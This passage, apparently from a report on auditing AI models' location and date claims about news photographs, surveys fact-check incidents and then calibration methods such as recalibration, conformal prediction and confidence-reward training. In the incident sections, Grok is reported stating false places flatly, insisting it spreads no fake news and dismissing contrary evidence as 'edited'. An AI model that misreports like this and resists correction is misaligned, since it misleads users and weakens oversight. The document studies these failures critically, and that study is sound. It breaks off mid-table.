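For each answer, the auditor should save the full text, the date and time, the language, the product and model version, and any pages or posts the assistant opened. Full Fact used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without choosing a specific model, so nobody can be sure which versions produced the errors.

Hidden instructions can change too. Adam Berry, a data scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that Grok's published instructions include one to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased. Berry suspected that this contributed to the mistake about the girl in Gaza but couldn't confirm it. An auditor who saved the instructions on the day of the test could at least compare answers before and after a change.

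A full record also preserves answers that may later be deleted. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that when users asked Grok about a fire in March 2026, it gave a wrong answer that has since been deleted.

### The graves in Minab

After the strike on the school, photographs of rows of fresh graves spread online. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) traced one to Reuters, whose caption dated it to 2 March, and matched the site to the cemetery in Minab. AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI harms, reports that Gemini and Grok attributed an authentic photograph of the graves to unrelated disasters in Turkey and Indonesia. Factnameh reports that Grok named Jakarta and at other times explained the same images differently.

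These summaries establish that the places were wrong but don't quote the answers, so a coder can't tell from them whether Gemini or Grok hedged. The source of the error is also unclear. Alt News found an X post with more than 600,000 views that said the picture was an old one from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Grok may have repeated that rumour, the rumour may have started with an AI answer, or both errors may have come from confusion with a similar photograph. A log of the posts that Grok read would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

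### The photographs from Gaza

The wording is clearer in several cases from the summer of 2025. In July, Jehad Alshrafi photographed a malnourished child in Gaza City for the Associated Press. When a user asked Grok what year the pictures were from, it answered without hedging that they were taken in 2016 in a hospital in Yemen, and added, "They do not depict current events in Gaza." Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake*, found that people then shared this answer on other platforms as proof that the pictures were old.

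Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, describe a similar error about a photograph by Omar al-Qattaa of Agence France-Presse. It showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, but Grok identified her as a Yemeni girl photographed in October 2018. When someone challenged this, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It acknowledged the error in a later reply, but the next day it again placed the photograph in Yemen. A French member of parliament who had posted the authentic photograph faced accusations of spreading disinformation.

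Grok also reversed its correction about the photograph of the girl begging for food. On 28 July it named the right photographer, date and city. About 30 hours later it called the image "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq", according to Dirga. The technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach, interviewed by Orsini and Mahieddine, points out that telling a chatbot it is wrong changes neither its training data nor its later training. A correction can affect the rest of that conversation, but the next person may get the old answer. An auditor who challenges an assistant should therefore ask the original question again in a new conversation.

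When Orsini and Mahieddine showed the picture of Mariam Dawwas to Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, it named Yemen, as Grok had, so comparing the two assistants' answers would not have exposed the error. They may have agreed because both were trained on similar famine photographs, or because Le Chat found Grok's widely shared answer online.

### The fires in Glasgow and Tehran

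On 8 March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. An account on X posted a video of it with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and a user asked Grok, "what do you think about it?" Grok's reply began, "This video captures firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building." It then called the scene "consistent with" reports of Iranian missile debris, according to RTÉ. Coding the whole answer as hedged would be a mistake, because the reply stated the city as fact and hedged only the link to the missiles.

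Grok later changed the date to 2024 but still described the clip as a residential fire in Tel Aviv. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT matched the same video to footage of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, supposedly posted by an Israeli news outlet on 26 October 2024. The exact date and street make this answer look better researched than Grok's first one, but the city is still wrong. Grok also insisted that a genuine photograph from the scene was AI-generated, before apologising for misidentifying the video, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

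Grok identified a video of burning drainage channels in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users added a correction note and sent footage of the real wildfire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer. Grok replied that it had checked the sources again and that the clip still matched. RTÉ quotes it as dismissing the Persian signs in the video, some of the best evidence against its answer, as "edited".

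Some reported errors are hedged. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) examined an AI-generated image that supposedly showed a victim of an attack on a train in Huntingdon, England. Grok said that it "appears to be a genuine photo", while Google Lens called it a still from a BBC news report, with no hedge.

### Evidence that assistants can do well

Assistants look better in tests planned in advance and reported in full. Bellingcat's June 2025 test covered 20 models and 25 travel photographs, and a few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens. They won by a small margin, and the other models did worse than Google Lens, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

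Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated the test two months later with newer products. It dropped five of the photographs because an earlier article had published them. The other 20 were also the group's own holiday pictures, some with signs or distinctive buildings and some without. Google's AI Mode did best overall and was the only product to recognise a hotel and a Ferris wheel by the beach in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Many older models had named Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking chose France.

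ChatGPT's o4-mini-high had been the leading model in June, and GPT-5 was considerably worse at this task. Users could not go back to o4-mini-high because OpenAI removed the option to select it when it released GPT-5. A good audit result can therefore stop being accurate when a company updates its product.

In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Sean Goedecke compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with two later ones, and the results support the same conclusion.

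| Model | Median error | Answers within 25 km | Answers within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.2 km | 58 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163.3 km | 26 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 156.5 km | 39 | 161 |

A prompt that users had recommended for locating photographs with o3 raised the model's median error to 102.3 kilometres. The models may have seen some of the public-domain photographs during training, so their errors may be larger on new ones. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.5, so they don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, from autumn 2026, would perform.

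Bellingcat's scores don't measure calibration. Bellingcat scored answers from 0 to 10 and gave a 0 when the model didn't try to name a place, so abstaining earned no credit. It does report that even the best products sometimes confidently named the wrong location. It is also easier to test models fairly on holiday pictures than on war footage, because holiday pictures don't usually come with a false caption or many posts repeating it.

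A wrong or partial answer can still help someone who checks it. When Full Fact's fact-checkers were working on *From London to Java*, ChatGPT gave them coordinates in Indonesia that led them to a Google Street View match for one clip in a compilation. The matched location was not the one in the video they were investigating, and they double-checked everything ChatGPT told them.

### Why collected incidents cannot measure calibration

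The reported incidents show that assistants sometimes state a false place or date without hedging. To calculate how often hedged claims are right, an evaluator also needs cases where the assistant was correct, but fact-checkers rarely write about an assistant that correctly says "probably Gaza". They are also more likely to report an unhedged error than a hedged one, because an unhedged error is more convincing. The Tow Center test avoided this problem because CJR reported the results for all its queries.

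Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, 600 without a hedge and 400 with "probably". For both assistants, 60% of the answers with "probably" are correct. Of the unhedged answers, 90% of Assistant A's are correct, but only 60% of Assistant B's are.

| | Flat and right | Flat and wrong | "Probably" and right | "Probably" and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 540 | 60 | 240 | 160 |
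| Assistant B | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 |

Journalists might report one in ten of A's unhedged errors but one in forty of B's, perhaps because more people see A's answers, and one in eighty of each assistant's hedged errors. Their articles would then describe six unhedged and two hedged errors from each assistant. Someone who collected the articles would see no difference between the two, even though A's unhedged claims are far more reliable than its hedged ones and B's are equally reliable whether hedged or not.

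Collections also cover products unevenly. Grok dominates these cases partly because its replies on X are public, whereas conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are usually private, and partly because X users ask it so many questions. RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February 2026, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. Most of that day's mentions were probably not about where a picture came from, but even 1% would be 18,000. A few dozen known errors are therefore not enough to tell whether a product is nearly always right or often wrong.

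Counting articles also overstates the number of errors, because outlets report the same ones. RTÉ's account of Grok includes three cases that other organisations had already covered: the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, the girl begging for food and the Glasgow fire. An evaluator has to merge reports of the same error before counting.

Incidents are more useful as test material. An auditor can use the Glasgow clip to test whether an assistant still repeats a false caption, and the Minab video to test whether its answers have become consistent. Because the fact-checks are now online, the auditor should also add new images and video that pose the same difficulty, such as an unpublished video of a fire paired with the name of the wrong city.

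Researchers could also use Grok's public replies to measure calibration in real use. Over several weeks, they could collect every question about the place or date of a picture, save the replies before anyone deletes them, and draw a random sample. Fact-checkers would then try to establish the true place and date of each sampled picture, including those nobody had complained about. Some pictures would remain unsolved, and leaving them out would favour the easy ones, so the researchers would have to report the number of unsolved pictures for each hedge.

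## Correcting confidence without retraining

Most teams that build a product on another company's model can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, edit its answers before users see them, and connect it to tools such as reverse image search. New instructions take little effort to try. Editing the answers requires a set of photographs with known places and dates, and some methods also require asking the model about each photograph many times.

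### Warning the model about a user's hint

In GeoHint, an experiment with imprecise hints, Zhang and Wang tested whether a short warning would stop models from repeating the location in the user's question. They warned models that this location might be inaccurate or refer to a different nearby area, and told them to rely mainly on what they could see. They compared 8,215 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair were about the same photograph and hint, but only one was given with the warning.

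| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Legible sites: correct within 1 km | 55.2% | 59.2% |
| Legible sites: answer repeats the hint | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| Illegible sites: correct within 1 km | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| Illegible sites: answer repeats the hint | 29.4% | 21.0% |

The models followed the warning at both kinds of site, but accuracy improved by 3.94 percentage points at legible sites, where they could recognise something in the picture. The 0.46-point gain at illegible sites was too small to distinguish from chance. At legible sites, the warning helped most when the hint was 3 to 6 kilometres away, raising accuracy from 48.2% to 54.2%. The gain also varied by model, from 6.5 points for Qwen3-VL-235B to 0.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

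The warning also made answers less specific. The share that named a building or something equally precise fell from 27.9% to 24.7%. Zhang and Wang treat this as a drawback, but a user is better off with the right neighbourhood than with the wrong building. They don't report how many of the lost building names were correct, so it's unclear whether the change was good.

The researchers' second idea was a checklist. Before answering, the model had to record what it saw in five categories (infrastructure; vegetation; architecture; the script on signs; and terrain, climate and vehicles) or write "not visible". They tried this with three of the models on 2,538 pairs of answers from 18 sites, and it failed every criterion they had set in advance. Accuracy did not change at illegible sites and rose by 1.04 points at legible ones, which could easily be chance. With nearby hints at illegible sites,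 the typical error still equaled the distance of the hint.

The models filled in the checklist, marking only 7.0% of the entries "not visible" and always writing something about architecture. A long list of observations is therefore poor evidence that a model has identified the place correctly. The checklist might still have a modest benefit, because its test was smaller than the test of the warning and the margin of error allows for a gain of about 3 points at legible sites.

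Both experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. A developer who adds the warning has to measure again how often hedged claims are correct, because answers hedged with "probably" may now be right more often.

### Asking for hedges that match internal confidence

Developers can also instruct a model to hedge better. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default prompts, and that improving them took explicit instructions or further training. *MetaFaith* (Liu et al.) compared many such instructions using the faithfulness score, where random hedging scores about 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1.

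A simple request to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and its phrasing made little difference. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples or a persona, added no more than 0.08 to any model's average.

MetaFaith uses one language model to write an instruction for another. The most effective version describes the second model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. The developer puts this text in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. On ten sets of text questions, the method raised models' average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge. The largest relative improvement was 61%. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons.

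Much of the benefit came from the examples of hedging phrases. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with a prompt that omitted the description of self-awareness, and 0.75 with the full prompt. The description helped, but this doesn't show that the model consulted its own uncertainty.

When Liu and Cohan gave a prompt of this kind to four models, the models' average internal confidence varied less from one hedge to another, so a developer could learn less from whether a model wrote "likely" or "possibly". For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread between hedges fell from 29% of the average to 13%, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 17% to 12%.

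Another prompt, Fact-and-Reflection, aims for calibration against the facts by having the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. In tests on four models, it lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29, which is worse than hedging at random.

None of these studies of hedging used photographs, and most of the models in *MetaFaith* are now old.

### Rewording hedges with marked answers

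Recalibration corrects the wording after the model has answered. The developer checks a few hundred answers, calculates how often claims with each wording were right, and replaces each wording with a phrase that readers take to mean that percentage. In the earlier example of 200 claims, readers took flat assertions to be 95% certain, but only 70% were right. Readers took "probably" to mean 70%, so the product should change "This is Marseille" to "This is probably Marseille".

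The claims that already said "probably" were right 60% of the time. If the product leaves them unchanged but adds "probably" to the flat assertions, which were more reliable, the two groups will look the same. This improves calibration but makes it harder to discriminate between more and less reliable claims.

| Correction | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.61 |
| Flat assertions become "probably" | 0.045 | 0.58 |
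| Each group gets its own phrase, which readers take to mean 70%, 60% or 44% | 0 | 0.61 |

Even the best version of recalibration leaves discrimination at 0.61. Recalibration gives all 80 flat assertions the same confidence, so it can't separate the 24 wrong ones from the rest. It could improve discrimination only if the hedges ranked claims in the wrong order, for example if claims with "possibly" were right more often than claims with "probably".

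The ECE of zero is also too low, because it comes from the same answers that supplied the percentages. The developer should use one part of the marked answers to choose the new phrases and another to test them.

When some hedges are rare, fitting a curve through all of them is safer than measuring each one separately. Platt scaling, a common way to do this, converts the original confidence *c* into

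new confidence = σ(*w* × logit(*c*) + *b*),

where logit(*c*) is the natural logarithm of *c* / (1 − *c*), σ reverses that conversion, and *w* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the marked answers. In the example, the best fit is *w* = 0.305 and *b* = 0.005, which turns 95%, 70% and 40% into about 71%, 57% and 47%. These are close to the true accuracies of 70%, 60% and 44%, although the curve has only two numbers to adjust.

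*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewords an answer to match a corrected confidence estimate. The system estimates how confident the answer sounds, corrects that figure with Platt scaling, and finds hedging phrases in a prepared list that express a similar level of confidence. A language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases. This conveyed the corrected confidence more reliably than giving the model the number and letting it choose its own words.

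The researchers fitted the correction to the first 30% of each of three text question sets and tested it on the rest, using five open models. Calibration error fell by up to 58%. They also report a 66% improvement in "faithfulness", by which they mean how unsurprised a reader would be to learn the right answer, not a match with internal confidence. They used three language models in place of human readers, so a product team would still need to check the new wording with people.

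*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) also corrects hedges after they are produced, by creating a map from old phrases to new ones. The paper applied this method to radiologists as well as language models. A developer can read such a map and spot an odd substitution before users see it.

### When a correction stops working

A correction based on one kind of image can be wrong for another. In the earlier example, claims with "probably" were right 80% of the time for holiday photographs but 45% for war footage.

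Yeh and colleagues found that corrections can carry over better than this suggests. They applied each correction to the other two sets of questions, and calibration improved every time. When they based confidence on the agreement between 20 answers, the average error fell by 30% to 62% on the new sets. A correction learned from one set sometimes worked better on another set than that set's own correction. They attribute this to models being miscalibrated in the same direction on both sets.

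A correction fitted on one kind of image should help somewhat with a new kind if the assistant is overconfident about both, though it may be too large or too small. If the assistant is overconfident about the original kind but underconfident about the new one, the correction will make its confidence about the new kind less accurate. Marking even 50 answers about the new kind could reveal whether the correction shifts confidence far in the wrong direction.

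### Giving a range of dates

For dates, the assistant can give a range of years instead of a hedge. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing the width of the range so that it contains the true date at a chosen rate. With 100 dated photographs and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Ask the assistant to estimate the year of each photograph.
2. Record how many years each estimate is off, in either direction, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
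3. Take the 91st smallest error.
4. If that error is 6 years, report every new estimate plus or minus 6 years. An estimate of 2016 becomes "between 2010 and 2022".

For *n* photographs and an accepted failure rate *α*, the position in the list is (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the position is 91. If the new photograph is the same kind as the other 100, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a combined ranking. The chance that its error is no larger than the 91st smallest of the other 100 is therefore at least 91/101 = 90.1%. Using the 90th would give 89.1%, just below the 90% target.

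The method works even if the assistant is bad at dating photographs, but the range will then be wide. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the guarantee doesn't by itself make sets of possible answers small.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 100 photographs and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption may not hold for breaking news. The dated photographs have to come from earlier events, some of which the model's training data may cover. Pictures of a new event also resemble one another, so an assistant that mistakes this week's earthquake for one in 2011 may make the same error on hundreds of them. The 90% rate could still hold on average over many years of questions even if nearly every date range for this earthquake was wrong.

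Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, provide the nearest demonstration, although they used a separate program rather than an assistant to estimate dates. They trained it on the numerical descriptions that image models produced for 4,800 artworks made between 1401 and 2000, then used 600 more works to adjust its date ranges and another 600 to test them. With the image model CLIP, ranges that should have contained the true date 80% of the time did so only 63.7% of the time. Conformal adjustment raised this to 80.5% but widened the average range from 178 to 235 years. A program that ignored the pictures reached 82.5% with ranges 448 years wide, so coverage (how often the ranges contain the true date) has to be reported together with width.

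The results also varied widely between periods, which the average does not show. With another image model, SigLIP2, the adjusted ranges contained the true date for 95.4% of eighteenth-century works but only 60.0% of fifteenth-century ones. The estimates tended towards the middle of the 600 years. On average, they were 87 years too late for fifteenth-century works and 69 years too early for twentieth-century works. An assistant that has seen few photographs from a period could make a similar mistake.

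Calibrating each type of image separately can help if each type has enough dated examples. A 90% range needs at least nine per type. Automatically adapting the threshold to similar images is less promising. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried this on several image collections and found that the gaps in coverage stayed about the same.

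### Ranges that vary with the photograph

A fixed margin of 6 years is too wide for a picture with a dated newspaper in it and may be too narrow for an empty field. An alternative is to ask the assistant about each photograph many times and start from the spread of its answers. Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026), in *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, did this for measurements of pavements in Seoul. They asked four models about each of 514 photographs 30 times and took the range that contained the middle 90% of the answers. Conformal prediction then gave the amount *q* to add at each end:

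[lower end − *q*, upper end + *q*].

This correction raised the share of ranges that contained the true width or slope from 17–47% to about 90%. It was necessary even when the answers agreed closely. Among the quarter of images with the narrowest ranges, the uncorrected range missed the true value in up to 96% of cases.

The models usually overestimated the width of the pavement, so the researchers also corrected the two ends of each range separately. This narrowed the ranges by 6% to 33% without reducing coverage. The same method would suit an assistant that tends to date photographs too late.

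The approach fails when the answers don't vary. The researchers dropped Claude Opus 4.6 after a pilot test because it gave the same width all 30 times for each of ten images. A fixed margin would still work for such a model, because the margin depends only on how far the estimates are from the truth.

Conformal prediction can also produce a list of possible countries, but the list may be useless. If none of the 30 answers for 15% of the test photographs names the right country, a list with a 90% guarantee would have to include every country for every photograph. When Lieu and colleagues asked four models to grade pavement condition from A to E, this happened with three of them, and the method returned all five grades every time.

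### Choosing between a city, a country and no answer

Once the confidence figures are reliable, the product needs a rule for how specific to be. The rule depends on what a right answer is worth and what a wrong one costs. If a right claim earns *v* points, a wrong one loses *L*, and abstention earns nothing, a claim with probability *p* of being right is better than abstention when

*p* > *L* / (*v* + *L*).

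Suppose a newsroom gives 2 points for the right city and 1 for the right country, and deducts 4 for a wrong place. Naming a city is then better than not answering only if the city has a probability above 67%, and naming a country only if the country has one above 80%. To be the best choice, the city must also have a higher expected score than the country.

| Photograph | Izmir | Turkey | Score for "Izmir" | Score for "Turkey" | Best choice |
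|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous clock tower | 95% | 98% | 1.7 | 0.9 | Izmir |
| Ordinary street | 60% | 90% | −0.4 | 0.5 | Turkey |
| Dark interior | 40% | 70% | −1.6 | −0.5 | No answer |

For the third photograph, "probably Turkey" would be well calibrated, but the newsroom would rather have no answer because it might print the place in a caption. A wrong place does less harm to a researcher who will check every lead. If a wrong place loses only half a point, "Turkey" scores 0.55 and "Izmir" scores 0.5, so both are worth mentioning with their hedges.

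The product should use recalibrated probabilities at each level, because stated confidence can be high even when the model confirms a false location. Recalibrating cities and countries separately can produce an impossible result, such as 60% for Izmir and 55% for Turkey. The product should then raise the figure for Turkey to at least 60%. Its instructions must also let the model answer "unknown" at every level, or the model will keep naming places that the rule would reject.

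For dates, the product can follow the rule that Lieu and colleagues used for pavements. They judged whether a pavement met the legal minimum width only if the whole range for its width was above or below that minimum. If a user asks whether a picture shows an event in 2023, a range of 2010 to 2016 supports a "no". A range of 2014 to 2026 doesn't settle the question, and the assistant should say so.

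### Using search results and credentials

Search results and embedded metadata can justify a much larger change in confidence than new wording can, as long as the assistant claims only what each source supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same image on a page dated 3 May 2018 | The photograph existed by that date | When before then the photographer took it, and where |
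| A news agency's copy with a caption and credit | The place, date and photographer | Mistakes in the caption |
| A similar but different photograph | A possible event to investigate | Whether the two show the same event |
| A signed record from a camera | The time and any position that the camera recorded | Whether its clock was right, and whether it was pointed at a screen or a print |
| A signed record from editing software | What that software did to the file | When and where someone took the photograph |

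Finding an earlier copy of an image online can narrow its conformal date range. If the range is 2010 to 2022 and the same image was online on 3 May 2018, the assistant can report "between 2010 and 3 May 2018". This doesn't weaken the 90% guarantee, because it removes only impossible dates. The product has to confirm that the two images are the same and that the page's date is genuine, since a website can add a picture to an old article. For an edited video, an earlier upload limits the dates of only the shots that appear in that upload.

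One earlier copy is enough to disprove a claim that a picture is from this week, but a failed search doesn't prove that the picture is new. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures have been online before, and a reverse image search finds 66% of those, as it did in the experiment by Tonglet and colleagues. It will find 33 of the old pictures and miss 17. It will also find nothing for the 50 new ones, so after a failed search the chance that a picture is old is

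17 / (17 + 50) = 25%.

If the assistant searches by text description and this finds only 10% of old pictures, a search with no match lowers the chance that the picture is old from 50% to just 45/95 = 47%.

A valid credential shows who or what signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't confirm the caption that someone later attaches to the picture. A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, because many cameras don't create credentials and many websites remove them.

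### One answer, rewritten

In an invented example, a user uploads a picture of a collapsed building and asks, "Is this the Izmir earthquake?" The assistant replies, "This appears to be Izmir, Turkey, probably after the October 2020 earthquake." The hedges don't show which part of the answer is doubtful, and the assistant may have taken the city and event from the question.

The picture contains Turkish shop signs and three readable number plates, two of which begin with 23, the code for Elazığ province in eastern Turkey. A reverse image search finds the same picture on a news page that a web archive saved on 25 January 2020, without a location or credit. The file contains no credential. In tests on similar photographs, the assistant was right about the country 97% of the time when it could read signs and plates, and right about the province 72% of the time when it relied on plate codes. The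 country therefore needs no hedge, and the province needs "probably". The assistant has no basis for naming a town or a photographer. The rewritten answer is:

> This is Turkey, as the shop signs and number plates show. It is probably Elazığ province, because two of the three plates I can read have its code, but cars travel and I can't identify the town. The picture was online by 25 January 2020, so it can't show the Izmir earthquake of October 2020. It may show the earthquake that struck Elazığ on 24 January, but the page I found doesn't say where the picture was taken. I didn't find the photographer's name.

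## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A developer who can retrain a model can reward it for stating its confidence accurately. The usual reward counts only right answers, which encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for misstated confidence, a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

### A reward for honest confidence

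In RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, and then states its confidence *q* as a number from 0 to 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The first term pays for being right, and the second is the Brier score for that answer.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |
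| 50% | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 | 0 − 0.5² = −0.25 |

Saying 90% instead of 50% gains 0.24 if the answer is right and loses 0.56 if it is wrong, so it pays only when the chance of being right is above 70%. More generally, if that chance is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its probability of being right, *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.35 if it states 50% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

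A model that states calibrated confidence receives an average reward of *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not have this effect. A model could avoid any penalty by naming a place that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, while a calibrated answer at 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues also warn against replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. The calibrated answer at 60% would then average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

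The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, on 20,000 questions that came with eight paragraphs each. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had too little evidence, as a multimodal assistant would if asked where a photograph of a blank wall was taken. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets.

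| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on questions similar to those in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar sets it did much better than the usual reward, but its ECE of 0.21 was still high. The model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question also sometimes added up to more than 100%, as if it had answered "Izmir, 70%" in one conversation and "Athens, 60%" in another.

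Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

Guo and colleagues later used the same reward in a different algebraic form and got similar results on text questions, with ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049. They also trained a model to flag doubtful steps while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a flag and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earned −2 without a flag and 0 with one. Flagging therefore earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. A small classifier then determined whether each flag should trigger a search. The combined system sent 88% of the model's wrong answers to search, compared with 15% before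 training. An assistant trained this way could run a reverse image search as soon as it flagged a sign it couldn't read, before settling on a city.

### Training the wording

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number, but users mostly read words. A year earlier, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had trained a model to choose its wording based on how it affects readers. They define a text as calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

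Llama 2 7B first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs made a claim, the merged version expressed high confidence in it. Llama 2 then learned to write merged paragraphs like these itself.

In the second step, a program simulating a reader took each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If a paragraph about a photograph leads the simulated reader to give Izmir 60%, and Izmir is right, the reward is ln 0.60 = −0.51. If the simulated reader gives Izmir 5%, the reward is −3.0. A logarithm is safe here because a deliberately wrong answer doesn't help the reader find the right one.

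The trained model was much better calibrated than a version trained only to be factual, and it was at least as accurate. This also held with human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew. The researchers trained the model on trivia, but the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people. In the biographies, the model made more claims that were true but less precise, which helped its accuracy score. A model that learned the same habit with photographs might write "southern Europe" when it could have named the city.

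In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to state its confidence in numbers can also improve the calibration of confidence it expresses in words. Their method averages the Brier penalty over every confidence figure from 0 to 100, weighting each figure by the probability that the model gives it. If the model has answered wrongly and is 70% likely to write "90" and 30% likely to write "50", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Training shifts probability towards the figures with smaller penalties. The method needed only 2,000 training questions with one answer each.

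On five sets of text questions, this training lowered the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.277 to 0.108 when the model stated its confidence as a number. The researchers also asked the trained model to express its uncertainty in words, and used GPT-4o to convert the wording into percentages. The ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model's wording. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to verbal hedges, though GPT-4o may not interpret them as people do.

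The method can also help a team that can't retrain its assistant. When the researchers trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers, Llama's confidence figures had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Llama's figures were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.59.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

An assistant can get a place wrong because it misread the picture or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it saw. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, published in April, trained vision-language models to give a separate confidence for each step. The model describes the picture and reasons from its description, then states a visual confidence *v* and a reasoning confidence *r*. The harmonic mean of the two is its confidence in the answer:

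confidence = 2*vr* / (*v* + *r*).

The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.60.

| What went wrong | Visual | Reasoning | Combined | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread a blurred sign for Valença, in Portugal, as "Valencia" and chose Spain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Find a sharper copy |
| The model correctly read "Café Valencia" and chose Spain, but the café is in Bogotá | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Look for other clues to the country |

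The combined figure is the same in both rows, so a product that showed only that figure would hide the difference. The two parts also can't be read as ordinary probabilities. If the answer is right only when both steps are right, a 30% chance for one step limits the chance of a right answer to 30%, not 45%. Training partly corrects for this because it penalises the combined figure with the same Brier term as RLCR.

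Visual confidence is harder to train because nobody has marked the model's descriptions right or wrong. The researchers estimate a target from two signals. They hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They also measure how spread out the model's token probabilities are with the full picture, since a narrow spread suggests that the model is sure of what it sees. Their score is

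log(change when the picture is hidden) − log(spread).

They compare this score with those of other descriptions in the same training batch, convert it to a number between 0 and 1, and penalise the gap between that number and the stated visual confidence. A description with an average score gets a target of 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are correct. Visual confidence therefore measures relative certainty, and it can still be high when the model firmly misreads a sign. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, the score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

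Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, geometry and logic. These are the averages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
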